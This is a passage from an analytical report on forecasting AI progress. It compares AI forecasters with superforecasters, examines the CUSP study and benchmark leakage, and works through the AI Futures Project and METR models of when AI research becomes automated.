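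By July 2026 the best AI systems were roughly level with superforecasters. Lightning Rod's post *AI reaches human superforecaster range* gives that month's overall scores as 69.3 for the superforecasters, who were still first, and 67.7 for the company's own model, which was fourth. On market questions, Cassi's system overtook the superforecasters at the end of June and led them by 76.6 to 75.6 on 11 August.

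The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* claims parity, not superiority. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate overall, a gap like the observed one would arise by chance about 41% of the time. The comparison is also indirect, because the superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024 and the AI systems answered different ones later, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

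The adjustment makes old scores misleading. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* correctly reported that superforecasters led 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions. By August the superforecasters' score had fallen almost five points, although it was based on the same 2024 forecasts. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) traced the drop to the scale, which shifts with the difficulty of the whole question pool.

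Dominus also found that much of the score on market questions comes from the recent market price that forecasters see with each question. Submitting that price unchanged would score 70.9, and 442 of the 527 entries did significantly worse. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters showed much sign of beating the price, and neither result is statistically significant after correcting for the 527 tests. Dominus considers the correction unnecessary for these two because other people had singled them out in advance.

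ForecastBench runs its own basic models with and without the market price. They scored 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, and the lower score is barely better than always answering 50%. These models lack the research tools of the best entries, so the gap is probably smaller for a system like Cassi's. But a forecaster with a question that no market covers can't assume the published scores apply.

A separate contest compares people and bots directly by giving them the same questions. The table shows the average score of the ten best bots against ten professional forecasters on Metaculus, where zero is a tie and a negative score means the professionals won.

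| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the summer gap was far too small to be significant, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In two quite different tests, therefore, the best systems performed about as well as excellent human forecasters on ordinary questions.

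The progress of AI forecasters was itself fairly easy to extrapolate. Earlier in 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* used past scores to project parity with superforecasters in June on dataset questions and in August on market questions. AI systems reached parity in May on dataset questions and at the end of June on market questions.

### CUSP and scientific advances

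Few of these questions concern science. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a test called CUSP from 4,760 advances that became public between January 2024 and March 2026. About a quarter of the advances were in AI. They asked six language models up to four kinds of question about each advance: whether it would happen by a given date, which of four technical approaches would work, how the model would solve the problem, and when the result would appear.

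In one advance, compounds strengthened morphine's effect in mice without adding to its side effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4, the newest model tested, predicted that nobody would show this by December 2025 and selected the wrong approach from the list. It predicted the result for November 2029, almost four years after it actually appeared in December 2025.

GPT-5.4 chose the correct approach for 79% of advances made after its training data ended, compared with 25% for guessing. It scored 49% at predicting whether an advance would happen, and none of the six models scored above 53%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models were also overconfident in these predictions.

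The written solutions suggest why good reasoning didn't lead to good forecasts. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, the score for specific detail rose from 2.9 to 6.2 out of 10, but the score for alignment with the scientific problem and the approach that succeeded rose only from 2.2 to 3.3. A problem may have many plausible solutions, and knowing enough to describe one well isn't enough to predict which will succeed first.

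Some of the poor results probably come from the test's design. For each real advance, Wu and colleagues wrote an altered claim and counted it as false if the original paper's abstract didn't support it. Another team could have achieved the altered version, which would make "yes" the right answer. Still, on these questions about 100 AI advances, people who read the same evidence as GPT-4o were right 73% of the time, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o. The participants answered after many of the events had happened, though they were told to skip any they recognised. GPT-4o is also an old model, so this comparison is weak evidence about current ones.

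All six models predicted dates that were too late, with a median error of 6.5 months for GPT-5.4 and 26 months for GPT-4o. The choice of events matters even more here, because CUSP includes only advances that had already happened by March 2026. Suppose 100 advances are equally likely to arrive at any time in the next four years, and a forecaster sensibly predicts two years for each. If the test ends after one year, it includes only the earliest 25 or so, which took six months on average, so the forecaster's predictions for them look 18 months too late.

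Wu and colleagues also found that always guessing the average date of the test events beat every model. But no forecaster could have known that average, and GPT-5.4's test events all fell within about seven months, so any guess near the middle was bound to do well.

### Six forecasts of the same benchmarks

Wu and colleagues also asked the models about the future, which avoids this selection problem. They gave each model the record scores from April 2026 on several benchmarks and asked it to predict the scores at later dates. The table shows the range of predictions for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

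| Benchmark | Record in April 2026 | Forecasts for October 2026 | Forecasts for October 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 56.8% | 59–68% | 62–74% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 64.7% | 68–75% | 73–82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 94.6% | 95.2–96.5% | 96.2–97.8% |

For Humanity's Last Exam without tools, the lowest forecast for October 2026 implies a gain of 2.2 points in six months, and the highest implies a gain of 11.2, about five times as much. The GPQA forecasts are much closer together only because the scores are near the ceiling. The models' forecasts of the GPQA error rate for October 2027 range from 2.2% to 3.8%.

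Some of the answers are inconsistent. DeepSeek R1 forecast a record of 64% without tools in April 2027 and 62% six months later, although a record can't fall. The open model GPT-OSS made the same kind of mistake when forecasting the record with tools. A straight line on a logistic scale would never produce this error, so a forecaster who asks a language model about several dates should check that the answers are consistent.

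On another benchmark, OSWorld-Verified, which tests how well AI can operate a computer, the record was 79.6% in April 2026. The models had to forecast when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 reached that score in May, earlier than any of the six had predicted.

### Answers that leak into the test

Researchers often test forecasters on past events, because waiting for new ones takes months. A language model may have read about those events during training, and a search engine may return pages written after they happened.

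CUSP shows how much search can affect a model's score. GPT-5.4 scored 0.24 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for predicting the dates of advances from after its training data ended. It scored 0.31 with search limited to earlier pages and 0.75 with unrestricted search, because it could then look up many of the answers. A backtest that allows unrestricted search would therefore overstate the model's forecasting skill.

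Leakage from training is harder to measure. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems on a Benchmark?* (2026) reports that language models, given only the names of two AI systems, correctly picked which would do better on a benchmark 77–80% of the time. They were less accurate on systems released after their training data ended, but a simple regression on features of the names, which used no language model, lost about as much accuracy on those systems. The newer systems are evidently harder to rank, so the drop need not mean that the language models had memorised the older results.

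A simulated world gives a cleaner test, because nobody can have written about its future. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) used Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer players build rival civilisations. Language models read a report on the game at turn 60 and predicted, for example, how many cities a civilisation would have at a later turn. The researchers already had the rest of the game, which they hid from the models, so they could score the predictions immediately. They used a game mainly to get results quickly, study rare events, and replay it with one thing changed.

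Across 30 models, rankings on the yes/no questions correlated at 0.43 with rankings on ForecastBench's dataset questions and at 0.48 with rankings on the ECI, where 1 would mean identical rankings. General capability therefore helps, but it accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in rank. Forecasting seems to need something that most benchmarks don't measure. However, skill at predicting rule-based game players may not carry over to the real world.

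The models also forecast distant events in the game poorly. For nine selected models, the average squared error on yes/no questions rose from 0.205 at 30 turns ahead to 0.264 at 210 turns, which is worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. On questions about treasuries, about half of the outcomes at the longest ranges fell below the forecasts' 10th percentile, when only 10% should have. A language model's prediction interval for several years ahead will probably be too narrow.

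### Shared errors and hidden reasons

Averaging works best when forecasters make different mistakes. If n forecasts each have an error variance of σ², and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If the correlation between forecast errors is ρ = 0.6, averaging ten forecasts cuts the typical error by 20%, and averaging a million cuts it by less than 23%. Language models were trained on much of the same text, and many systems use the same few commercial models and news services, so their errors are likely to be correlated. Three of the six models in CUSP gave exactly 62% for Humanity's Last Exam without tools in October 2026.

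Results from Metaculus fit this pattern. In spring 2026 the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots all scored around −2. Larger teams did worse, and in the summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1. Weak bots explain much of that decline, so a few strong systems with different sources and models are a better choice than a large team.

It is also hard to find out why a system gave a particular number. A set of decision trees may contain thousands of branches. A language model writes an explanation, but the explanation may not describe what produced the forecast, and its arguments can sound just as reasonable when they are wrong. For the morphine advance, GPT-5.4 wrote that the true claim was too new and narrow to be likely, then cited the large amount of ongoing research as a reason to expect the false one.

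A model that has seen a market price may copy it. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, points out in *Not So Fast* that one model's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. Dominus warns that a resemblance can't prove copying, since good forecasters tend to agree with good markets. Changing a model's input reveals more about what it relies on than reading its explanation. When ForecastBench withheld the price, its basic models lost about 16 points, which shows how much they depended on it. A forecaster can do the same with a forecast about AI by removing a trend chart or an expert's prediction and asking the model again.

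### Questions about AI itself

Superforecasters are a poor benchmark for forecasting AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's own FrontierMath forecast of 32% for the end of 2026 was higher than most, but AI reached 94% by September.

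AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, the top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. In September OpenAI published an AI solution to the one on the equations for fluid flow. A single surprise at 5% proves little, but Alexander says that both groups have underestimated AI progress every year. Some experts don't think AI is an exception that needs explaining.

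The usual instructions may contribute to the problem. The Metaculus prompt includes reminders that "the world changes slowly most of the time" and that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. This advice is sensible for elections and treaties, but when a quantity doubles every few months, the status quo is the growth rate, not the current level. A forecaster could rewrite the prompt to make this clear and compare the results.

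Language models may also be weaker on the questions that matter most to policy, such as how AI progress would change if governments restricted chip exports. About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought the systems were still behind the best human forecasters on conditional questions.

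Too few questions about AI have resolved to measure forecasting skill on them directly. In spring 2026, Metaculus used 99 questions on all subjects to estimate the gap between bots and professionals, with a margin of error of 3.6 points in either direction. With ten questions of similar variability, the margin would be about 13 points, too wide to detect anything but a very large difference. For AI questions it would be wider still, because one unexpectedly good model can settle many of them at once.

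On this evidence, a language model is useful for collecting data, suggesting considerations and making quick forecasts about the next few months. For a benchmark score or a time horizon, the forecaster should also record a plain trend-line forecast, and give the language model more weight only if it does better than the trend line on questions that resolve later.

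## Simulating AI progress and updating the simulation

A trend line can't show what will happen if AI starts to speed up the research that improves it. A forecaster who expects this could bend the line upward by hand, but would have to guess where and how sharply. A simulation calculates the bend from assumptions about how much research AI can do, how much that speeds up progress, and how quickly new ideas get harder to find. But the forecaster has to supply many more inputs, some of which nobody has measured.

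Simulating AI progress is worthwhile only if the growth rate is likely to change a lot during the forecast period. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, METR's time horizon grows tenfold in a year. If progress became 10% faster, the horizon would grow 13-fold, a difference within the margin of error of a one-year forecast. If progress became 1.7 times as fast, the horizon would grow 51-fold. A trend line is therefore good enough for forecasting next spring's benchmark scores, but not for forecasting when AI will take over AI research.

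### Three inputs and a date

The AI Futures Project has a very simple model for forecasting Automated Coder, the milestone at which a leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, start from coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1 and assume that it doubles at a steady pace. If u₀ is the uplift today, u_AC the uplift at Automated Coder and D the doubling time, the wait is

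t = D × log₂((u_AC − 1)/(u₀ − 1)).

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 at Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus 1. That quantity must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, when the group published the model, Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

The inputs are uncertain. A METR study found uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought these were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4. The table shows the effect of changing one input while keeping the others at Kokotajlo's medians.

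| Input changed | Wait for Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 months |
| Uplift today is 1.2 | 33 months |
| Uplift today is 4 | 13 months |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 months |
| Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 months |

The doubling time of 3.5 months is based on Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The gain (uplift minus 1) grew 12-fold, which implies a doubling every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because Anthropic's Mythos model was ahead of the company's long-term trend. Staff may well exaggerate, but this doesn't affect the doubling time if they always overstate the gain by the same factor. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for other researchers who think uplift is growing more slowly.

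Uncertainty about the target matters less for uplift than for time horizons. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wasn't sure whether coding automation would require an 80% horizon of one month or 100 years. Those horizons are ten doublings apart, while uplifts of 20 and 32 are less than one doubling apart.

### Drawing the inputs at random

A Monte Carlo simulation turns this formula into a distribution of dates. Suppose the 80% ranges are 1.4 to 3.5 for today's uplift, 3.5 to 7.1 months for the doubling time, and 10.5 to 39 for the uplift at Automated Coder. These ranges are invented, but their medians are Kokotajlo's. The doubling time and the two uplifts minus 1 each follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Three of 10,000 random draws might look like this:

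| Uplift today | Doubling time | Uplift at Automated Coder | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 4 months | 25 | 21 months |
| 3 | 6 months | 15 | 17 months |
| 1.3 | 7 months | 30 | 46 months |

With these ranges, the median wait is still about 21 months, and the 80% interval runs from 11 to 34 months, or from July 2027 to June 2029. More runs would hardly change these figures. A probability p estimated from n runs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), so 10,000 runs already give a 50% figure to within about half a percentage point. The interval's width comes almost entirely from the ranges chosen for the inputs.

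This simulation draws each input independently. The AI Futures Project's full model links some inputs, so that in runs where AI gets better at coding quickly, it also tends to get better at choosing experiments quickly. Linking inputs that push the date in the same direction makes very early and very late dates more common.

### The full AI Futures Model

The simple model has no feedback, because the doubling time stays the same throughout each run. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) lets the pace change as AI takes over more of the research.

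Each run starts with projections of a leading company's computing power and research staff, both of which eventually grow more slowly than they do now. Staff and AI use part of the computing power for experiments, which lead to better algorithms. Better algorithms and larger training runs raise effective compute, which determines how capable the AI is. A more capable AI does more of the research in the next step of the run.

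AI takes over coding first. The share of coding tasks it can do rises along an S-curve as effective compute grows. The tasks it can't yet do slow down coding as a whole, because finishing the automated ones faster makes up for only a little of the delay. By default, the S-curve levels off at 105%, so that AI reaches 100% at some finite level of capability. With a ceiling of exactly 100%, people would always be better at some coding tasks.

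Automating coding isn't enough to automate research, because a company that can write experiments instantly still has limited computing power to run them. The model therefore tracks research taste, the group's term for skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The group guesses that the best researchers get about four times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. A Superhuman AI Researcher matches the best human researchers, so a company that has one no longer needs human researchers.

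Whether progress then explodes depends on whether AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. With Eli Lifland's inputs from December 2025, if taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the last in the median case. But in 38% of runs, each doubling was faster than the one before. The same equations can therefore produce either superintelligence within months or an acceleration that fades until more computing power is available, a range of outcomes that can't be seen from a single median date.

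The model also needs an estimate of how much effective compute Automated Coder requires. In the first version, the forecaster chose a time horizon that would be long enough for Automated Coder and extrapolated METR's trend to reach it. In August 2026 the group added two alternatives, based on coding uplift and on the leading AI company's revenue. The uplift method uses today's uplift and its growth rate to fix the lower part of the coding S-curve, then finds where the curve reaches 100%. Each forecaster weights the three methods and mixes their distributions.

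Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave him nearly the same date. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because he chose the inputs to all three. Lifland and colleagues tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, but they acknowledge that they may have favored inputs that gave the answers they expected. Lifland had also seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his inputs for the full one.

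None of them treats the output as a final forecast. With Brendan Halstead's inputs, the August model gave a 70% chance of Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80%, partly to allow for things the model leaves out.

### METR's simpler model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, which makes it hard for an outsider to see which of them drive the result. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Thomas Kwa reduced it to eight in February 2026. Let S be the efficiency of algorithms, C computing power, L the number of human researchers and f the share of AI research that AI can do. Research output is

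R = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ,

and algorithms improve at the rate

S′ = R × S^(1−β).

The first formula assumes that people work only on the tasks AI can't do, and that these tasks are the bottleneck. If AI does 90% of the work, the same staff can concentrate on the remaining 10% and finish the whole job ten times as fast. Research output grows much less, because experiments still need computing power. With the exponent α = 0.25, ten times the labour gives only 1.8 times the output.

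The exponent β measures how much harder each further improvement becomes. With β = 0.5, once algorithms are 100 times as efficient, research output must be ten times as large to keep them improving at the same percentage rate.

A third formula closes the loop:

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E)).

Here σ is the logistic function, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the research, and v sets how quickly automation increases with capability. The logistic function never reaches 1, so AI never does all the work.

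Kwa's median date for 99% automation is in 2032, a little later than constant growth in effective compute would give. He put f between 25% and 50% in January 2026. With values near the middle of his ranges, moving from 37.5% to 99% takes about two million times as much effective compute. Algorithmic efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. At that pace, the increase would take 5.7 years, until September 2031. In this model, the boost from automation therefore doesn't quite offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas and the slowdown Kwa assumes in staff and computing power after 2029.

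The exponent β and the speed of automation v have the largest effect on the date. Even with β at 0.9, near the top of its range, the median date is 2034. METR suspects that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. That claim is too strong, because Kwa based his model on the AI Futures Model and took many of his input ranges from earlier models and from asking around. Agreement between the two models shows that the extra complexity doesn't produce the early dates, but they could both be wrong about how capability turns into automation. Kwa considers a hindcast infeasible, because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

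### titotal's critique of the earlier model

The AI Futures Project became widely known in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. It came with a simulation that forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", a somewhat more demanding milestone than Automated Coder. In June, titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, went through the code and published a long critique. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts some objections and rejects others.

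The simulation started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and, with median inputs, a doubling time of 4.5 months. In 45% of runs, each doubling took 10% less time than the last. Infinitely many doublings then take only 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months even if AI does nothing to speed up research. When titotal put 2030 into the formula, the result was a negative number with an imaginary part.

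The group argues that a horizon measured in human working time should eventually become infinite, because no task that people can do is too long for an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length. This argument is a good reason to expect a curve of this general kind if such an AI ever arrives, but it doesn't support the figure of 10% or any particular date. The group concedes that its reasoning about this was underdeveloped when it published the model.

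The accelerating curve depends little on its starting point. One of the thresholds for a superhuman coder was a horizon of ten years. The curve reaches it in about 37 months from a starting horizon of 15 minutes, and in about 45 months from 15 nanoseconds. A starting horizon 60 billion times shorter therefore delays the milestone by only eight months. On a plain exponential, the delay would be more than 13 years.

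The group replies that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because how easily the horizon doubles depends on how capable the AI already is. Under this rule, an AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would need 16 years for its first doubling. This is sensible, but it means a simulation must not draw the starting horizon and the doubling time independently.

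titotal also ran the simulation backward and found that it fit the past poorly. The original code implied that AI research was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, although one of the model's forecasters had estimated that AI tools were speeding it up by between 3% and 30%. The accelerating curve also fit the older time horizons badly.

A bug caused much of this. AI's speed-up of research was supposed to rise from 1.1 at the start of a run to 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrived. At the halfway point, the code gave √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.1. The forecasters had meant to interpolate the speed-up minus 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.9. Correcting the bug delayed the median by nine months and made the accelerating curve fit past horizons much better. The AI Futures Project admits that the good fit was partly luck, because nobody had tested the fit before publication.

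A more elaborate version of the model was supposed to start from the date when AI would reach a very high score on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. The write-up showed a curve fitted to past scores, but the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves. The group says the curve informed those choices and agrees that its explanation wasn't clear enough.

titotal's broader conclusion was that people shouldn't base life decisions on a model with so little theory or data behind it. The group answers that people have to make such decisions anyway. Someone choosing whether to spend years at law school, for example, is betting on AI timelines even if they never think about them, and the group believes that a rough model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. That is a fair defence of building the model, but it doesn't justify much confidence in the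 result. Fixing the problems found by titotal and another critic, along with a few smaller ones, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%, without any news about AI.

### What the group changed

The new December 2025 model pushed the date back further. With Lifland's median inputs, the accelerating version of the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, while the new model predicted one in December 2031. The AI Futures Project divides the five-year difference roughly as follows.

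| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates of the inputs, mostly about the time horizon trend | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before it can fully automate coding | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments included as an input | 1 year |

The second row includes a conceptual mistake in the old model, which assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, algorithms would improve twice as fast forever. The benefit of a one-time doubling should fade because ideas get harder to find.

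Since then, the dates have moved in the other direction. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He shortened his estimate of the doubling time of METR's horizon from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the 80% horizon needed for Automated Coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The lower requirement removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the four-month doubling time. Lowering it was a personal judgment that, unlike the change in the doubling time, no measurement could have confirmed.

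### How far one parameter can move the date

The most influential of these judgments is about how hard each further doubling of the time horizon is. In the AI Futures Model, each doubling takes d times as much effective compute as the last. If effective compute grows steadily, the horizon grows exponentially when d = 1, faster than that when d is below 1, and slower when d is above 1.

If effective compute grows steadily and the first doubling takes τ months, n doublings take

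τ × (1 − d^n)/(1 − d)

months, or simply τ × n if d = 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes four months and that the target is 12 doublings away. Starting from 27 hours, 12 doublings lead to a horizon of about 55 working years.

| Difficulty factor d | Time for 12 doublings |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19 months |
| 0.9 | 29 months |
| 0.92 | 32 months |
| 1 | 48 months |
| 1.05 | 64 months |
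| 1.1 | 86 months |

Parameter values from 0.8 to 1.1 give dates more than five years apart. In the full model, slower growth in computing power delays the late dates further. METR reports that changing this parameter alone can move Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. With Kokotajlo's other inputs from December 2025, changing from accelerating to exponential growth moved the date by five years, to 2034.

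There is little evidence for choosing d. Lifland tried to estimate it from his own experience of programming, without first working out what his answers would imply. He compared the increase in difficulty from a one-hour to a four-hour task with the increase from a one-week to a four-week task, which gave a d of about 0.93. Comparing weeks with years gave about 0.7. The group chose a median of 0.92, because 0.7 fit past data badly and seemed too aggressive. Past horizons can't determine d, since curves that diverge widely in the future fit them about equally well.

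This is a good reason to prefer coding uplift as a starting point. Lifland and colleagues expect uplift to grow somewhat faster than exponentially too, but the target is only about four doublings away, so a small error in d compounds less. With a first doubling of five months, lowering d from 1 to 0.9 shortens the wait from 21 months to 18.

### Keeping the runs that match new evidence

Forecasters can update a simulation by keeping only the runs that match what has happened since they were generated. Each run contains a whole history, including values for dates that have now passed, so forecasters can compare those values with the real ones. They then take the new forecast from the matching runs and don't need to choose new inputs by hand.

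Filtering the runs this way applies Bayes' rule. The original runs represent the prior, and the remaining runs represent the posterior. Parameter values that often lead to the observed value become more common among the remaining runs, so the filter updates all 33 parameters at once, including those that nobody can measure directly.

The AI Futures Project updated its simulation in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold (about 2^0.8). Even the most aggressive of the forecasts they had published less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by at least that much by November.

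Speeding up overall AI progress 1.7-fold requires far more than a 1.7-fold gain in staff productivity. In Kwa's model with α = 0.25, raising research output 1.7-fold takes 1.7⁴, or 8.4, times as much labour, which means AI doing 88% of the work. The true requirement would be higher, because part of overall progress comes from buying more computing power, which AI researchers don't speed up.

When the group kept only the runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher became February 2027. Before the update, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of reaching this milestone before 2029. The group compared the result with several simpler extrapolations.

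| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Simulation filtered for a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of how much coding and research Anthropic automates | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolation of how much AI speeds up research per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Exponential extrapolation of the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

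Several of these methods rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent forecasts would be. The simulation gives the earliest date partly because it includes further speed-up from automation, which the extrapolation of research taste leaves out. The other reason is that the surviving runs usually start from a high level of ability, with AI's research taste already matching the median human researcher's by September 2026.

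Filtering the runs on one value reveals much less about the acceleration's growth rate than about its level, so adding a second value can change the forecast. When the group kept only runs that had a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026 as well as 1.7-fold in November, it got later dates than with the November value alone. Between those two values, the acceleration minus 1 grows from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling every 3.3 months. In most runs that reached 1.7 by November, it was growing faster than that, so the extra condition removes the steepest runs.

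### When the evidence surprises the simulation

A result that had less than a 4% chance may mean that unlikely inputs were the right ones, that the equations are wrong, or that the measurement is wrong. Filtering assumes the first, because it can only select from runs that the existing equations produced.

Suppose, for example, that a forecaster was 90% sure that the equations were adequate, and thought the observation 4% likely if they were and 30% likely if they weren't. After the observation, by Bayes' rule, the probability that the equations are inadequate rises from 10% to 45%, so the forecaster shouldn't rely on the filtered runs alone. Lifland and colleagues considered both new inputs and changes to the model's structure as explanations, but reached no strong conclusions.

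The structural explanations lead to different forecasts. If AI helps research more than the equations allow, the model should include a stronger feedback loop, and early dates remain plausible. If Anthropic's scores rose partly because it caught up with a training method that OpenAI already used, the model should include a temporary boost that fades. Without that term, filtering would treat the temporary gain as feedback and extend it into the next year, making the forecast dates too early.

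Other details of the surviving runs can help distinguish these cases. If the runs match the acceleration for the right reason, AI should actually have about the research taste of a median researcher. The evidence is mixed. In August, Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts, but only on tasks with checkable answers. In November, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests of AI systems useful. Designing tests is closer to a researcher's work than solving tasks with checkable answers, so the surviving runs may well overstate AI's research taste.

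The measurement is also very uncertain. METR would not be surprised if the overall acceleration were 1.3 or 3, which would put AI's part at about 1.2 or 2.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Much of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers, which may not reflect messier research.

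A filter can allow for such errors by weighting each run instead of keeping or discarding it. The weight is the likelihood of METR's estimate if the run's acceleration were the true one, assuming the measurement error follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The next table applies this method to 1,000 invented runs, of which 4% have an acceleration of 1.7. It treats METR's range of 1.3 to 3 as an 80% interval and assumes AI's 80% share is exact.

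| AI-driven acceleration in the run | Share of runs before | Share after an exact filter | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 70% | 0% | 47% |
| 1.3 | 26% | 0% | 42% |
| 1.7 | 4% | 100% | 11% |

The exact filter keeps only the fastest runs, whereas the weighted version gives them just 11% of the total weight. If METR's range were a 95% interval, the fastest runs would still get only 28%. The weighted forecast moves toward earlier dates, but by much less than the exact filter's forecast. Uncertainty about the 80% share would make the shift even smaller, unless other evidence also pointed to a large acceleration.

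Lifland and colleagues say that a 1.7-fold acceleration is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, but Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimate that progress on the scenario's quantitative predictions was only at about 75% of the scenario's pace as of July. Progress may have sped up sharply since then, but a mismatch this large is also a reason to doubt the estimate of 1.7.

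Arguments outside the simulation also support early dates. Cotra reached a similar conclusion from the same METR report, writing that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. But both arguments start from METR's estimate, so if that estimate were too high, they would weaken along with the filtered forecast.

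The group's overall forecast is that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development substantially. This is less extreme than the median of the filtered runs, which is February, less than three months away. If the milestone hasn't arrived by spring, that will be some evidence against the fastest runs, though it comes after February in half of the filtered runs. A second estimate of Anthropic's acceleration would help more, because in the runs that reach a Superhuman AI Researcher in early 2027, acceleration should rise well above 1.7 beforehand.

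## Forecasting effects on work and the economy

Even if we knew when AI could do a certain job, we wouldn't know when companies would use it for that job or what would happen to the people who do it now. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November 2026. US unemployment that month was 4.0%, according to HRD America.

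Cost is one reason a large rise in capability can have little visible effect. Suppose, with invented prices, that a freelancer charges $600 for a project, an AI attempt costs $20, and checking the result costs $150. A client who tries AI first, and hires the freelancer only if it fails, pays on average

20 + 150 + (1 − p) × 600,

where p is the AI's success rate. At 2.5% this comes to $755, so trying AI first would waste money. At 41.3% it comes to $522, a saving of 13%. The two options cost the same at a success rate of 28%, so most of the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% would have changed nothing for this client. If checking cost $300, even the current success rate would be too low.

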